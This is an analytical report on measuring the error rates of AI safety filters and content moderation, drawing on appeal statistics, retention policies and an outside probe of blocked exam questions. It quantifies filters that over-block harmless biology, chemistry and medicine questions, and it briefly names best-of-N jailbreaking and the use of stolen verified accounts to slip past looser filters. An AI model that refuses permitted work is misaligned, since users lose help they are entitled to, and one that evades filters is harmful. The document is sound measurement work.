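If 5% of the platform's 48,000 appeal rejections were mistakes, they would add 2,400 errors to the total, more than the number of decisions it reversed.

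The 3% is a false discovery rate because it is a share of the platform's actions against users, not of all harmless posts or accounts.

### Who appeals

The overturn rate depends heavily on who bothers to appeal. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, w the chance that a user appeals a wrong decision, and r the chance that a user appeals a correct one. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

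Overturn rate = e × w / [e × w + (1 − e) × r]

Here are three platforms that all get 3% of their decisions wrong:

| Situation | w | r | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users appeal right and wrong decisions equally often | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Appealing is easy, and many users try their luck | 50% | 20% | 7% |
| Mostly users with a good case appeal | 50% | 2% | 44% |

Both chances depend partly on whether users know they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), a dispute body based in Dublin, received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It attributes the record month to strong engagement from user groups. It had also begun to cover Instagram and suspended accounts, so the growth is weak evidence about whether platforms were making more mistakes.

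Whether people appeal also depends on the effort required and what is at stake. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's analysis of official data on a personal blog, reports that users of the largest platforms filed one out-of-court dispute for roughly every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided in the second half of 2025. People who file these disputes often have a lot to lose. Suspended accounts quickly became the Appeals Centre's largest category, and the Centre notes that people can lose friends, memories or income when they are banned.

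Users also weigh their chances and the possible penalties when deciding whether to appeal. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in six months. YouTube reversed its original decision in only 9.6% of the complaints it decided. That could mean that its original decisions were unusually accurate, that it attracts many hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers are reluctant to admit mistakes.

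### Why reviewers reverse a decision

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong given the information available at the time. For example, a banned penetration tester may appeal with a contract showing she had permission to attack the system. Or a reviewer may agree that a user broke the rules but think a permanent ban is too harsh.

The appeal form determines how much new evidence reviewers see. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree or to supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. A platform that limits appeals this way would probably reverse fewer decisions, whatever its real error rate.

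Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, forwards the user's explanation to the platform before ruling. Platforms backed down at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from around 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some probably found the explanation convincing, while others may have found it cheaper to give in.

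Reviewers who can see the first verdict tend to agree with it, as labellers in an audit do, so a rejected appeal is weak evidence that the decision was right. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, rvarella wrote that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had reportedly closed accounts. A support reply confirmed that an error had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

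### Bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes counts of its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and from the 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
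| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. A faulty detection rule that flagged many honest users would produce this pattern, as would more lenient reviewers or a new appeal form that collected better evidence. Anthropic gives no reasons for the reversals, so readers can't tell from its figures which explanation is right.

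The number of wrong bans is even less certain. It is 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true number could easily lie between the two, since many bans probably fall on accounts created in bulk, whose owners would rather replace them than appeal.

Slow reviews also distort the overturn rate. An appeal still pending when a reporting period ends counts as an appeal but not as a reversal, so a growing backlog lowers the published rate. Anthropic's help page says replies are taking longer than normal after a recent launch.

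OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company publishes separate spreadsheets on complaints about its services in the EU.

Appeal figures from OpenAI would be hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions of service, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Few people appeal a warning, so a company that counts warnings this way will seem to have more satisfied users than one that counts only bans.

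### Internal complaints under the DSA

Social platforms reverse many of the decisions users challenge. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law took effect. Maynard puts the rate at 39.1% for the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome.

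The reversal rate reflects the quality of the complaints more than the overall error rate, although Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the EU's eight largest social platforms sent 630 million notices of individual moderation decisions to a public database in the same six months. Even if all 17.7 million reversals had come from those eight platforms, they would equal only 2.8% of the notices.

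TikTok shows the same contrast within one company. It reversed 46.2% of the internal complaints it decided, but Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions. The figures could both be right if mostly users with good cases complain, as in the last row of the table of three platforms. Complaints can also concern decisions by human moderators and posts that TikTok left up, which the 97.6% figure doesn't cover. If TikTok checked a random sample of automated decisions, that figure would support an error rate of about 2.4%. If it counted only mistakes that users had successfully appealed, the true rate would be higher.

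Reversal rates differ between services partly because the services do different things. Maynard finds that the online shop SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints and Google Shopping in 90.3%, probably because sellers can often fix or document a listing. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but reported no outcomes, so those complaints don't count towards the 39.1%.

Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight social platforms, even after the EU introduced standard templates. X, for example, sent almost no notices for the first 56 days of the period and then spread the backlog over the following months. Dividing a month's reversals by that month's notices would therefore give a meaningless rate.

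### Why dispute bodies disagree so much

Outside bodies rule against platforms more often still, but their rates depend on which cases they count:

| Decisions | Period | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All out-of-court bodies (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 85.5% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases | 2025 | 84.4% |
| User Rights, cases with a full legal review | 2025 | 72.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 88% |
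| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 59% |

Missing evidence explains much of the difference. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. It issued 7,378 default decisions and 2,907 decisions in which it could judge the content. Because default decisions are made without judging the content, they don't show whether the platform's original decision was right.

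Default decisions may also explain why platforms' moderation appeared to get worse during 2025. The Commission reported that dispute bodies had overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of the year. Maynard's figure for all large platforms in the second half was 85.5%. In June, the Appeals Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts, for which platforms rarely send the content. The Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, so most of the resulting default decisions would have come in the second half of the year, and they alone could have caused the jump.

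Disagreement rates vary by type of case even when the evidence is complete. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63% of cases about content they had left up, 52% of those about content they had removed, and 35% of those about suspended accounts. Suspensions are the closest match to the bans that AI companies let users appeal, but the 35% figure is based on fewer than 150 decisions. Those decisions also cover only cases where platforms happened to have the content, so they may not be typical.

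Dispute bodies also apply different standards. The Appeals Centre checks whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights, while User Rights conducts a legal review. Users can choose where to take a dispute and may prefer a body that often rules for them, which gives dispute bodies some incentive to do so. Two User Rights employees co-wrote the favorable account of its results.

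Winning an appeal also doesn't guarantee that the platform will change its decision. Eder and colleagues found that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended nearly 90% of the time, while Meta's platforms did so around 13% of the time. Counting restored posts would therefore give a much lower figure than counting favorable rulings.

### Asking for permission in advance

For professionals whose work regularly sets off a filter, AI companies offer something more useful than an appeal. In a verified-access program, people prove who they are and what they do, and the company then relaxes its filters for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

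| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on power grids or flight systems | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | None |

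Applicants can give the company information that the text of a request lacks. A testing firm can show an industry accreditation, for example, and an internal team can confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days with stronger evidence. Anthropic also offers a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals more permissive safeguards for biology.

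OpenAI announced a similar program in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The notice on a blocked request can also promote the program.

Whether blocking a request is correct or a policy error can depend on the user's status. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. An ordinary user gets a warning or a refusal, while a verified defender gets the code. When the next request is to run the exploit against a live website, the verified defender gets only defensive advice, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, carries it out.

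Verification can turn away honest researchers or approve attackers. Anthropic may refuse an organization because it can't confirm what the organization does, because of the legal environment the organization works in, or because the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. If the filter then blocks that organization's harmless work, the block is a false positive on the user-based count but correct on the policy-based count.

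### How verified access changes the error rate

Moving professionals out of general traffic can make a filter look much better without changing it. In the invented service, the filter wrongly flags 8,000 harmless exchanges. Suppose 5,000 of them come from security and biology professionals, who send only 50,000 exchanges. These professionals all join a verified program, where a looser filter wrongly flags 500 of their exchanges.

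| Traffic | Harmless exchanges | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before | 9,997,500 | 8,000 | 0.080% |
| General users, after | 9,947,500 | 3,000 | 0.030% |
| Verified professionals, after | 50,000 | 500 | 1.0% |
| Everyone, after | 9,997,500 | 3,500 | 0.035% |

The false positive rate for general traffic falls from 0.080% to 0.030%, although the remaining users are treated the same as before. The false discovery rate falls from 80% to 60%, because the 2,000 correct flags remain in general traffic while most of the wrong ones move out of it. The real gain is for the professionals, whose false positive rate falls from 10% to 1%. A company should publish the combined rate alongside the separate ones, so that readers can see both the improvement and who benefited.

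Using a looser filter for verified accounts than for general traffic can also hide misses. Suppose the general filter misses 20% of attackers' 2,500 harmful exchanges. If the attackers steal a verified account and move 100 of those exchanges there, and the looser filter misses 80% of the 100, total misses rise from 500 to 560, but the false negative rate in general traffic is still 20%.

### Making appeals more informative

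A company can learn much more from appeals if it changes how reviewers handle them. It can mix appealed cases with random unappealed ones and hide both the first verdict and whether anyone appealed. The reviewer judges the original record before seeing the user's explanation, then judges the case again and logs the reason for any change.

The 2,000 reversals in the earlier example might break down like this:

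| Logged reason | Reversals |
|---|---|
| The decision was wrong on the original record | 900 |
| The user supplied new evidence | 700 |
| The user broke the rules, but the penalty was too harsh | 300 |
| The policy has changed since the decision | 100 |

Engineers could use the first 900 cases to retrain the filter. Avoiding the next 700 would require better ways to establish who a user is, because a filter that reads only the text could not have avoided them. The last 400 aren't detection errors. Cases the company reverses because it has lost the record need their own category, or they will inflate the error count, as default decisions do at the dispute bodies.

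Reviewers can estimate the error rate from a random sample of unappealed cases, and they should draw a second sample from the rejected appeals. The same method works for individual blocked requests, even without a formal appeal. Suppose a service flags 10,000 exchanges and receives complaints about 80 of them. Reviewers could read all 80 and a random 400 of the other 9,920, then weight each group's error rate by its share of the 10,000 flags.

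## How far do privacy rules and promises limit measurement?

Reviewers can read those 480 exchanges only if the company still has the text and lets them see it. Many business customers have contracts that stop an AI company from storing their prompts and answers. Anthropic and OpenAI are also introducing systems in which their own staff need not see what the monitoring flags. A company can still count its flags under such promises, but checking whether the flags were right becomes harder, and measuring misses can become nearly impossible.

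### What each estimate needs

| To find out | The company needs |
|---|---|
| The trigger rate | Counts of flags and exchanges, but no text |
| The false discovery rate | The text of some flagged exchanges, and someone to judge it |
| The false negative rate | The text of a random sample of unflagged exchanges as well |
| Whether someone split a harmful task across sessions | Weeks of text, linked by account |
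| Whether a newly discovered attack worked in the past | Old unflagged text |

Short retention periods limit the measurement in the last row most. Suppose attackers use a new technique at a steady rate for 90 days before the company hears of it. If the company deletes text after 30 days, it will have lost two thirds of the cases before it starts searching. Anthropic still had transcripts from the months when contractors used Claude without a biology filter, and it could not have reviewed that period without them.

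Users can also remove data from the record by deleting their conversations. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic privacy policy under which the company removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days.

Data protection law rarely specifies how many days a company may keep personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a specific purpose for using personal data, use only the data needed for that purpose, and keep it no longer than necessary. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists preventing misuse as a purpose and mentions monitoring content to do so. A random audit could fit that purpose, but the company would have to justify how many conversations it reads and how long it keeps them.

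### Terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required data from Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts promised no storage. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, in best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

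The table gives the main terms for business use. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged material for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract.

| Terms | Unflagged exchanges | Flagged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | At least 30 days | Up to two years |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored | Up to two years |
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm |
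| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | Not stored | Not stored, except images of possible child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Not stored | Stored, and staff may read them |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | A sample, encrypted | Stored encrypted, for automated review only |

OpenAI can impose either of the last two arrangements on customers who normally have zero retention, for particular models and after written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks.

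In 2025, Google's terms let it store prompts and answers from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days to detect abuse. If human reviewers had seen a chat from the Gemini app, Google could keep it for up to three years, separately from the user's account. When a business uses Fable through Google's cloud, the text kept for 30 days stays in Google's systems.

Anthropic has since softened its rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pushback from business customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible companies can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. The live filter still checks all their traffic, so Anthropic can block their requests, but it has much less text for checking whether it blocked the right ones.

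Even where Anthropic stores the text, its access rules may prevent an audit. By default, none of its staff can read stored Fable conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records every access. Anthropic doesn't say whether a random audit of unflagged exchanges would also justify access. If it wouldn't, the company might have to rely on automated labellers to find the filters' misses in a month of stored conversations.

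### The bias from traffic that nobody can sample

Suppose the invented service gets 6 million of its 10 million exchanges from consumers, whose text it stores, and 4 million from businesses with zero retention.

| Traffic | Harmful exchanges caught | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| Businesses | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 2,000 | 500 | 20% |

Auditors who sample the stored text would report a false negative rate of about 10%, half the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but leave the bias in place. Sampling stored text could also overstate the rate, since a company has usually checked who its business customers are, and most of those customers have little reason to attack a filter.

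Filter error rates probably differ somewhat between business and consumer traffic, because businesses run long automated tasks that look quite unlike a consumer's chat, and attackers use access keys stolen from business customers. Consumer traffic is much easier to study. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's zero retention never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

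Stored business traffic can also underrepresent some regions. A customer who wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan, India or Canada must first get approval for reduced logging. A customer who chooses Europe can instead accept Safety Retention or Private Retention. Customers who store data in the United States face no such condition, so a random sample of OpenAI's stored business traffic probably contains too few exchanges in Japanese or Hindi. If a filter works badly in those languages, the sample would understate its overall error rate.

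Keeping only flagged exchanges, as OpenAI does under Safety Retention, creates a different bias. Reviewers can still audit the flagged exchanges months later, but not the harmful ones the filter missed, because the company has deleted them. Retraining can then make the problem worse. An archived Anthropic privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations flagged for safety review, partly to improve detection. Engineers who have only such examples can teach a filter to make fewer wrong flags, but they learn little about the attacks it doesn't recognize.

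Requiring storage doesn't fully solve the problem, because it changes who uses the model. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the June rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic's summer logs covered nearly everyone who used Fable, but not the most secretive customers, because they didn't use it.

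A company can at least publish the share of its traffic that an audit could sample, and report the filter's trigger rate separately for the traffic that an audit could not. If businesses with zero retention set off the filter five times as often as consumers, readers would know not to apply the consumer error rate to those businesses.

### Summaries and clusters

One way to study private conversations is to have a model read them and show analysts only the general patterns. Anthropic introduced a system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. It works roughly like this:

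1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software converts the summaries to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, such as "help with job applications".
4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.

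According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, employees get no access to the raw conversations.

Analysts can look for filter errors by comparing how harmful each group sounds with how often it was flagged. A harmless-sounding group with many flags suggests false positives, and a harmful-sounding group with few flags suggests misses. In 2024, Anthropic reported finding both. Its detectors had flagged people editing their own résumés and players asking about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. They had also missed some harmful material when users asked for a translation.

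The minimum group size makes this method much better at finding wrong flags than misses. Suppose a group must include at least 50 accounts. If 1,500 students trigger the filter with biology homework, their group qualifies. But if 40 accounts produce all 500 of the service's misses, no group made up only of those accounts can appear. The misses may end up in a larger group about programming or chemistry, whose description would be harmless. A short summary can also omit the one temperature or line of code that made an answer dangerous.

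Later projects used similar methods for different purposes. Anthropic used Clio to study which work tasks people give to Claude. In 2025 OpenAI and academic economists had models classify more than a million ChatGPT conversations by purpose, without any researcher reading the messages. Google researchers built Urania, a system resembling Clio that adds differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee.

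### Differential privacy

A minimum group size can't stop readers from working out one customer's count by comparing two published totals. If a company reports 5 misses among all its customers and 4 among all except one bank, readers know that the bank had one miss. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published number.

Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ by one exchange. A method satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

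P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one extra exchange can make any published result at most 10.5% more likely. Readers can therefore learn very little about whether a particular exchange was in the data.

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off on both sides. Its scale is the most that one exchange can change the count, divided by ε. Here that is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 14, and 95% of the draws lie within 30 of zero.

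| True count | Where 95% of published counts fall |
|---|---|
| 5 misses found in an audit | −25 to 35 |
| 8,000 wrong flags | 7,970 to 8,030 |

The noise barely affects the count of wrong flags but hides the misses. In about 30% of cases, the company would publish a negative number of misses. Projecting the count to all traffic doesn't help. If the auditors found the 5 misses in a 1% sample, those represent about 500 in all traffic, but the standard deviation of the noise also grows a hundredfold, to about 1,400.

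If the company chose a weaker guarantee of ε = 1, the published number of misses would usually be between 2 and 8, but adding or removing one exchange could make a given result up to 2.7 times as likely. Protecting whole accounts takes far more noise than protecting single exchanges. If one account can contribute up to 40 exchanges to a count, the noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 570. Even the count of 8,000 wrong flags could then be published as a number from 6,800 to 9,200.

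Keeping the sample secret can considerably reduce the noise the company needs to add. If nobody outside the audit knows which exchanges were in the 1% sample, each exchange already has a 99% chance of not affecting the result. The company can therefore achieve an overall ε of 0.1 for single exchanges by adding noise of only about 0.6 to the sample count, which is small compared with the sampling error on 5 hits.

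Differential privacy also adds noise only to the numbers that leave the protected system. Auditors inside it can work with exact counts, so rules about who may read the text usually matter more than noise for measuring misses.

### Review by the customer

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 to replace its own storage for customers with strict privacy duties. It planned to make the system broadly available later that fall, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring analyzes a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen access keys. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

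OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends a little more to the AI company. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it receives the category and severity of each alert but no content. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text if it wants to appeal. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that under its earlier policy Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer.

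Under both systems, it is mainly the customer who learns which flags were wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. But if a bank's security team clears 90 of 100 flags and tells nobody, Anthropic can't learn that 90% of them were wrong. OpenAI hears about wrong alerts mainly from customers who appeal, and they are as unrepresentative as other people who appeal.

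Customers could solve much of this problem by reporting four numbers a month and no text: how many flags they reviewed, how many were wrong, how many random unflagged exchanges they read, and how many of those were harmful. If 100 customers each read 600 random unflagged exchanges and found none harmful, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one miss in 20,000 unflagged exchanges. Neither company mentioned such reports in its announcement. The results would depend on each customer's honesty and standards, and a firm whose employee had misused the model might prefer not to report it.

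### Labels made before deletion

A company can also have a model label a random sample of exchanges immediately, then delete the text and keep only the label, the filter's decision, the filter version and the subject. The company could then count the four outcomes it needs to calculate every error rate.

Secure hardware can make the promise to delete more credible. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, keeps data encrypted while a computer processes it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the provider can't read the data even with full administrative control of the server. Through remote attestation, the hardware can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so a customer can check that the program releases only labels. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, OpenAI began a pilot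 with a few business customers in which prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing.

The drawback is that nobody can recheck a label once the text is gone. The earlier labeller recognizes 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones. A random million of the invented service's unflagged exchanges contain about 50 misses. The labeller marks about 45 of these, along with about 1,000 harmless exchanges. Without the text, experts can't identify the false alarms, so the company can only subtract the number it expects. If the labeller's false positive rate were actually 0.105%, the 50 extra false alarms would roughly double the company's estimate of the misses.

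The same labeller works well enough on the 10,000 flags. It marks as harmful 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful exchanges and about 8 of the 8,000 harmless ones, so the company would estimate 8,192 wrong flags, which is 2.4% too many. If borderline exchanges confused the labeller and it marked 5% of the harmless ones as harmful, the estimate would still be close, at 7,800.

Privacy protection therefore limits the measurement of misses much more than that of over-blocking. Wrong flags are numerous enough to measure despite noise, minimum group sizes and an imperfect labeller. Wrongly blocked users can also choose to show the company the text.

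Permanent deletion also prevents engineers from applying a new policy to old exchanges or searching them for a new kind of attack. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. OpenAI's Private Retention avoids some of these problems by storing an encrypted sample of requests alongside flagged content. Automated systems can relabel that sample later, but people still can't check the new labels except where the law requires it.

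### Surveillance or blind spots

Privacy advocates object that people behave differently when they think someone may read what they write. A patient may not ask about an embarrassing illness, and a journalist may not discuss a source. This chilling effect does harm even if nobody reads the conversation. It would also distort measurement, because the most sensitive harmless questions would disappear from the traffic.

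Stored text can also reach people the user never expected. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never held their data. When Anthropic promised in June to delete Fable data after 30 days "in almost all cases", a commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* took "almost" to mean the company could keep data for as long as it wanted.

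Safety teams answer that someone has to store earlier exchanges to connect the parts of a campaign spread over many accounts. Anthropic had commercial reasons not to insist on this, since it predicted in its August risk report that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it. OpenAI did not adopt the rule, and it announced Private Safety Processing that same month.

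The two sides have moved closer on where to store the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that a group of large US banks wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Anthropic accepts customer-controlled storage as enough for its monitoring. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* sets a stricter standard, under which the provider can't access the data at all. It points out that software must still decrypt text to scan it, even if no employee can see it, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

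These compromises are meant to detect misuse, but measuring how much misuse goes undetected requires more access, because someone has to read exchanges that the monitor did not flag.

That reading could be only a fairly small intrusion on most people's privacy. If auditors read a random 10,000 of 10 million exchanges, each exchange has a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Stratified sampling is more intrusive for some users. The earlier audit took half its labels from the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged traffic, so exchanges in that group had a 5% chance. Many of them would come from virologists and security researchers. As part of its verified-access program, a company could ask these professionals to let auditors read more of their exchanges in return for looser filters.

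## What can outsiders measure without the logs?

Researchers outside an AI company can't draw a random sample of its traffic, but they can send its filter harmless questions and count the blocks. A few dozen questions can show that a filter over-blocks a subject. They can't turn such results into an error rate for real use without information that only the company has. Testing for misses is harder because it can break the company's rules or the law.

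### A probe with 120 exam questions

In June 2026 someone using the handle seconds0 published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public AI benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sorted the subjects into three bands: plainly harmless (A), harmless but close to biology or chemistry (B), and expected targets of the filter (C).

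A script sent each question separately through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. It counted an error message about Anthropic's usage policy as a block. As a control, the script put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

| Subject | Band | Blocked by Fable 5's filter | Blocked with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | A | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | A | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
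| Econometrics | A | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | B | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | B | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | B | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | C | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | C | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered everything, so a fault in the script probably didn't cause the blocks. If disease-related names in the tester's setup had set off the filter, as apparently happened in the "hello!" case, the mathematics questions in Band A would probably have failed too.

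Overall, the filter blocked 43 of 120 questions, or 36%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 45%. That interval accounts only for chance in which questions came up, not for the choice of subjects. If the tester had replaced the 15 biology questions with 15 more mathematics questions, and the filter had passed them all, the block rate would have been 23%.

The 43 blocks also include 11 in virology, a subject the tester had expected the filter to target. The result for band B is more informative. The filter blocked 32 of those 45 questions (71%, interval about 57% to 82%), which is strong evidence that students of these subjects could hardly use Fable 5 at the time.

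On the user-based count, which treats any block of a harmless request as an error, all 43 blocks were false positives. On the policy-based count, the 26 blocks in biology and virology were mostly correct, because Anthropic was deliberately diverting almost all biology questions. The nine chemistry blocks are harder to defend. One stopped a question about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a three-component mixture. The medicine blocks, one of which stopped a question about muscle recovery after exercise, could count as either correct or errors.

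Two of the tester's conclusions are too strong for the data. The first is that the filter blocks high-school biology more often than virology. If it blocked both equally often, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would still occur about one time in ten. The second is that harmless content outside the life sciences is "clean". The filter blocked none of the 45 questions, but the true block rate could still be as high as 6%.

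Asking for one-letter answers also limited what the probe could measure. Fable 5's filter keeps checking while the model writes, and a single letter gives it almost nothing to check. Longer answers to the same questions might have triggered it more often.

### Why outside tests disagree

Other testers got very different results for the same model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch and saw it fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The tasks came from ten benchmarks of economically useful work. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's launch figure was under 5% of sessions.

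These figures could all be right, because each describes a different set of requests. They differ most in cybersecurity, where seconds0 found no blocks in 15 questions and Vals AI found that almost every request was blocked. MMLU questions are about concepts, and the filter may mainly block practical tasks. Or Claude Code may have rerouted some of the exam questions to a weaker model without an error message, in which case the script would have counted them as answered.

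Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted fallback answers from a weaker model and one that treated every refusal as a failure. The difference measures how much fallback reduces the loss from blocked tasks. Suppose Fable 5 triggered the filter on 15% of tasks and scored 80% with fallback answers but 70% without. The weaker model solved 10% of all tasks after a block, so only 5% ended with a block and no correct answer. That 5% may overstate the loss, because Fable 5 might have got some of those tasks wrong without the filter.

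### From exam questions to real traffic

Researchers can correct for an unrepresentative mix of subjects by weighting each subject's block rate by its share of harmless traffic:

False positive rate = Σ (subject's share of harmless exchanges × subject's block rate)

Here are the probe's block rates applied to three invented services:

| Subject | Block rate in the probe | Share, coding service | Share, general chatbot | Share, biology course |
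|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100% | 0.05% | 1% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 60% | 0.05% | 1% | 20% |
| Medicine | 53% | 0.05% | 3% | 20% |
| Virology | 73% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Everything else | 0% | 99.84% | 94.9% | 5% |
| False positive rate | | about 0.1% | about 3% | about 76% |

The same filter behaviour can give a false positive rate from 0.1% to 76%, depending on who uses the service. Outsiders can't tell which rate applies because they don't know what users ask. Public studies of AI use give some idea of what they ask, but a category such as "tutoring" doesn't show how many questions concern viruses. The company could solve this by publishing the share of exchanges in each subject, which would reveal nothing about individual users.

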